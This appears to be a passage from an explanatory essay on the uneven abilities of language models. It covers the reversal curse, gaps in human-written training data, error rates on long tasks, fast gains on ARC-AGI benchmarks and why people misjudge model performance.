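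Probability influences people too, however. Many read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the daughter had received the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would also turn "owl" into "own" when decoding a cipher, but that their accuracy would vary less from one cipher to another. They didn't test people, so the size of the difference is a guess.

### Facts that work in one direction

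Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the test, which uses invented celebrities so that a model can't have seen the facts before. Some training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others, about different people, put the description first. A model that has learned the sentence about Barrington can name the film she directed, but has trouble naming the film's director.

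A likely cause is the direction of training. Pretraining makes each word more probable after the words before it. Training on the sentence makes the film's title more probable after Barrington's name, but it doesn't make her name more probable after the title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the failure partly to this training objective. People also recall some things, such as the alphabet, better in one direction, but someone who has just learned who directed a film can usually answer either question.

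More text doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse persists after training on trillions of tokens, and attributes this to how unevenly text covers the world. Writers mention a few people and facts constantly but most of them rarely, so an obscure fact may appear only once and, unlike a famous one, in only one order. The paper's remedy is to train on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words of each name in their normal order. With the same amount of computing, this greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

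Researchers were still studying the problem in 2026 (for example, in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*), but it is unclear whether the strongest current models have it. A model that searches the web can find a fact in either order, so an ordinary user might not notice the weakness even if it remained.

### What human text leaves out

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) attributes many of the remaining gaps in models' abilities to missing training data. Text records what people said and did, but seldom how they noticed that a plan was failing or decided to try another. A model trained on such text may reproduce the results without the habits that led to them.

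Their main example is a small programming job. They asked GPT-5.1 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, to write a web page for practising three chess positions that the player can win in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of valid code, including a board with pieces that the user can drag. But none did the whole job reliably, most often because the chess positions were invalid. In one, it was White's turn although Black was in check. The researchers write that a novice programmer might struggle with the dragging but would at least make sure the page was usable for practice.

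Mineault and colleagues then gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeated feedback on its mistakes. It stuck with its failing approach instead of checking the positions with a chess library that its program had already loaded. Psychologists call this kind of persistence *perseveration*. In Kraishan's bias tests, by contrast, models were if anything too ready to abandon a failing project described in a prompt. Choosing well in a described case evidently doesn't ensure that a model will change course in its own work. But the chess page is a single task, and Mineault and colleagues expected that newer models might succeed at it.

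Their broader evidence concerns long tasks. Suppose a model has the same chance p of getting through each step without a fatal mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. If p is 99%, the model completes 80% of 22-step tasks and 50% of 69-step tasks. Making a task about three times as long therefore lowers the success rate from 80% to 50%.

Mineault and colleagues calculated the same ratio from measurements by the evaluator METR. For models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, success falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become about 5 times longer. For people, the same drop takes tasks about 25 times longer, though this figure rests on only two estimates, so the size of the difference is uncertain. People may lose less from extra length because they notice their mistakes and recover. Over the same range of models, the length of task that models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes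 to 16 hours. This suggests that models improved mainly by making fewer mistakes per step, not by recovering from them more often.

Models also can't learn on the job as an employee does. A new colleague who is told once that the office files its reports by date will probably remember next week. A model's internal numbers stop changing when training ends, so it can use a correction only while that correction is in its input. Software can save notes and supply them again, but this helps more with facts than with skills that take practice. Mineault and colleagues point out that a teenager learns to drive in about a dozen hours. That slightly overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because they have already spent years learning to see, move and judge distances.

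Models should also be weak at physical common sense, for a similar reason. People learn what happens to a cup at the edge of a table by dropping things, and they rarely write it down because every reader knows it. But the evidence here is weaker than for the other failures. In the ability profiles of Prunty and colleagues, models scored very low on keeping track of hidden objects, but those scores depended heavily on the method. When Studdiford and Lupyan asked people and models about soup and stoves, people made many of the same mistakes as the models.

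### How quickly the gaps close

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with hidden rules, shows how fast a gap can disappear. It tests the kind of flexibility that the models in the chess example seemed to lack. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. On a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Scores on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 also rose quickly. Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% eighteen months later.

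The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6.2 Astra come from the same model, so the last 30 points depended on how the test connected the model to the games. By Firestone's rule of fitting the task to each party, the adapted setup would be the better measure of what the model can do. The standard setup better indicates what a user can expect without such adjustments.

This partly supports Mineault and colleagues, who argue that progress concentrates where developers have good data and tests. ARC-AGI-3 gave developers a clear score to improve. But Mineault and colleagues also used the ARC tests to illustrate what models lack, and proposed filling such gaps with recordings of people's brain activity and thought processes. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed in eight months, presumably without such recordings.

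Other gaps are closing slowly. Dai and Fan found that the typical length at which models lose count rose only 1.6-fold from the earliest to the latest models in their sample, while the amount of text models can take in grew about 80-fold. Developers have had little reason to work on counting rows of identical letters, so the slow progress may reflect their priorities more than the difficulty of the problem.

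A gap can also seem to close when a model has improved only on the famous example. TechRadar reported that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry" but still stumbled over "cranberry", and suggested that OpenAI might have fixed specific words. Gains on ARC-AGI-3 are much harder to explain this way, because the player has to work out new rules in each environment. Still, even a perfect score on it doesn't show that a model will notice when it is stuck on a job that isn't scored.

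### Judging a model as one would a person

Inferring one ability from another is much less safe with models than with people. Human abilities tend to go together, so someone who explains a difficult tax rule correctly can probably also add up a column of figures. Mineault and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan of the "human generalization function", which describes how people predict a model's performance on other questions after seeing it succeed or fail. They conclude that people's intuitions about this are badly wrong. A user may trust a model with a task it can't do because it did well on a harder one, or stop using it for tasks it does well after one silly mistake.

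Asking a model how hard a question is may not help predict whether it will fail. McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the difficulty of 15 questions it had just answered wrongly, from 1 to 10, and it rated every one a 1. That was a small test of a 2023 model, but the voice mode that miscounted "seventeen" answered just as confidently. That case also shows that a product's name is a poor guide to how well it will perform, because a user who has had good written answers from ChatGPT may get a different and weaker model when speaking to it.

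Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains mathematically why a good average can mislead. In his model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answers at scattered points. Between two known points a and b it has to interpolate, and its expected squared error on a task x is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Wider gaps therefore produce larger errors, and users' tasks also fall in them more often. Gans compares this to crossing a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. If the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

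Doubling the number of known points halves every gap, so all the answers improve, but the gaps keep the same sizes relative to one another. Models can therefore make impressive progress and still fail in surprising ways. A user who can't see the gaps could be right to refuse a tool that might help someone who can.

Gans's result depends on gaps being random and on tasks falling anywhere along the line. In practice, developers work on the weak spots that users complain about, and users learn which tasks to give the AI. Both should make users' experience smoother than his model predicts.

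Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, offer a rough comparison with real models. They asked 30 versions of models, none of them current, for as many ideas as possible in answer to 155 scientific questions. The stronger models produced more ideas on average, but the number also varied more from question to question. Because the score had no upper limit, some of the wider spread comes with the higher average, so the result doesn't show that stronger models are more uneven relative to their average.

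### Strange to another kind of mind

People have odd failures of their own. McCoy and colleagues mention the blind spot in each eye and the back pain that comes from walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs. Human thinking has oddities too, such as a short memory for digits, and most people in Studdiford and Lupyan's study were right about the coffee on the table but wrong about the stew. An observer who took language models as the norm would probably find these failures as strange as we find a model that can't count the e's in "seventeen".

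The choice of questions also affects how human a model looks. McCoy and colleagues warn that tests written for people mostly target human weaknesses and can miss those that only models have, which would make models look more human than they are. Their own method has the opposite effect, because they chose tasks on which they expected models to do badly. The people who discovered adversarial images and KataGo's blind spot were also searching for failures. Users share a model's miscount of the letters in a word because it is funny, but rarely share correct counts or ordinary mistakes.

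These cases prove that models fail in ways people would not, but they don't show how common such failures are. To estimate that, researchers need questions that nobody picked for their strange results. The exams that Li and colleagues used come fairly close, and most models got the wrong answer on very few of the questions that students found easy. But those exams were written for people, and they don't include tasks like counting 400 identical letters. A random sample of users' actual questions would avoid both problems, although someone would still have to decide whether a person might have given each wrong answer.
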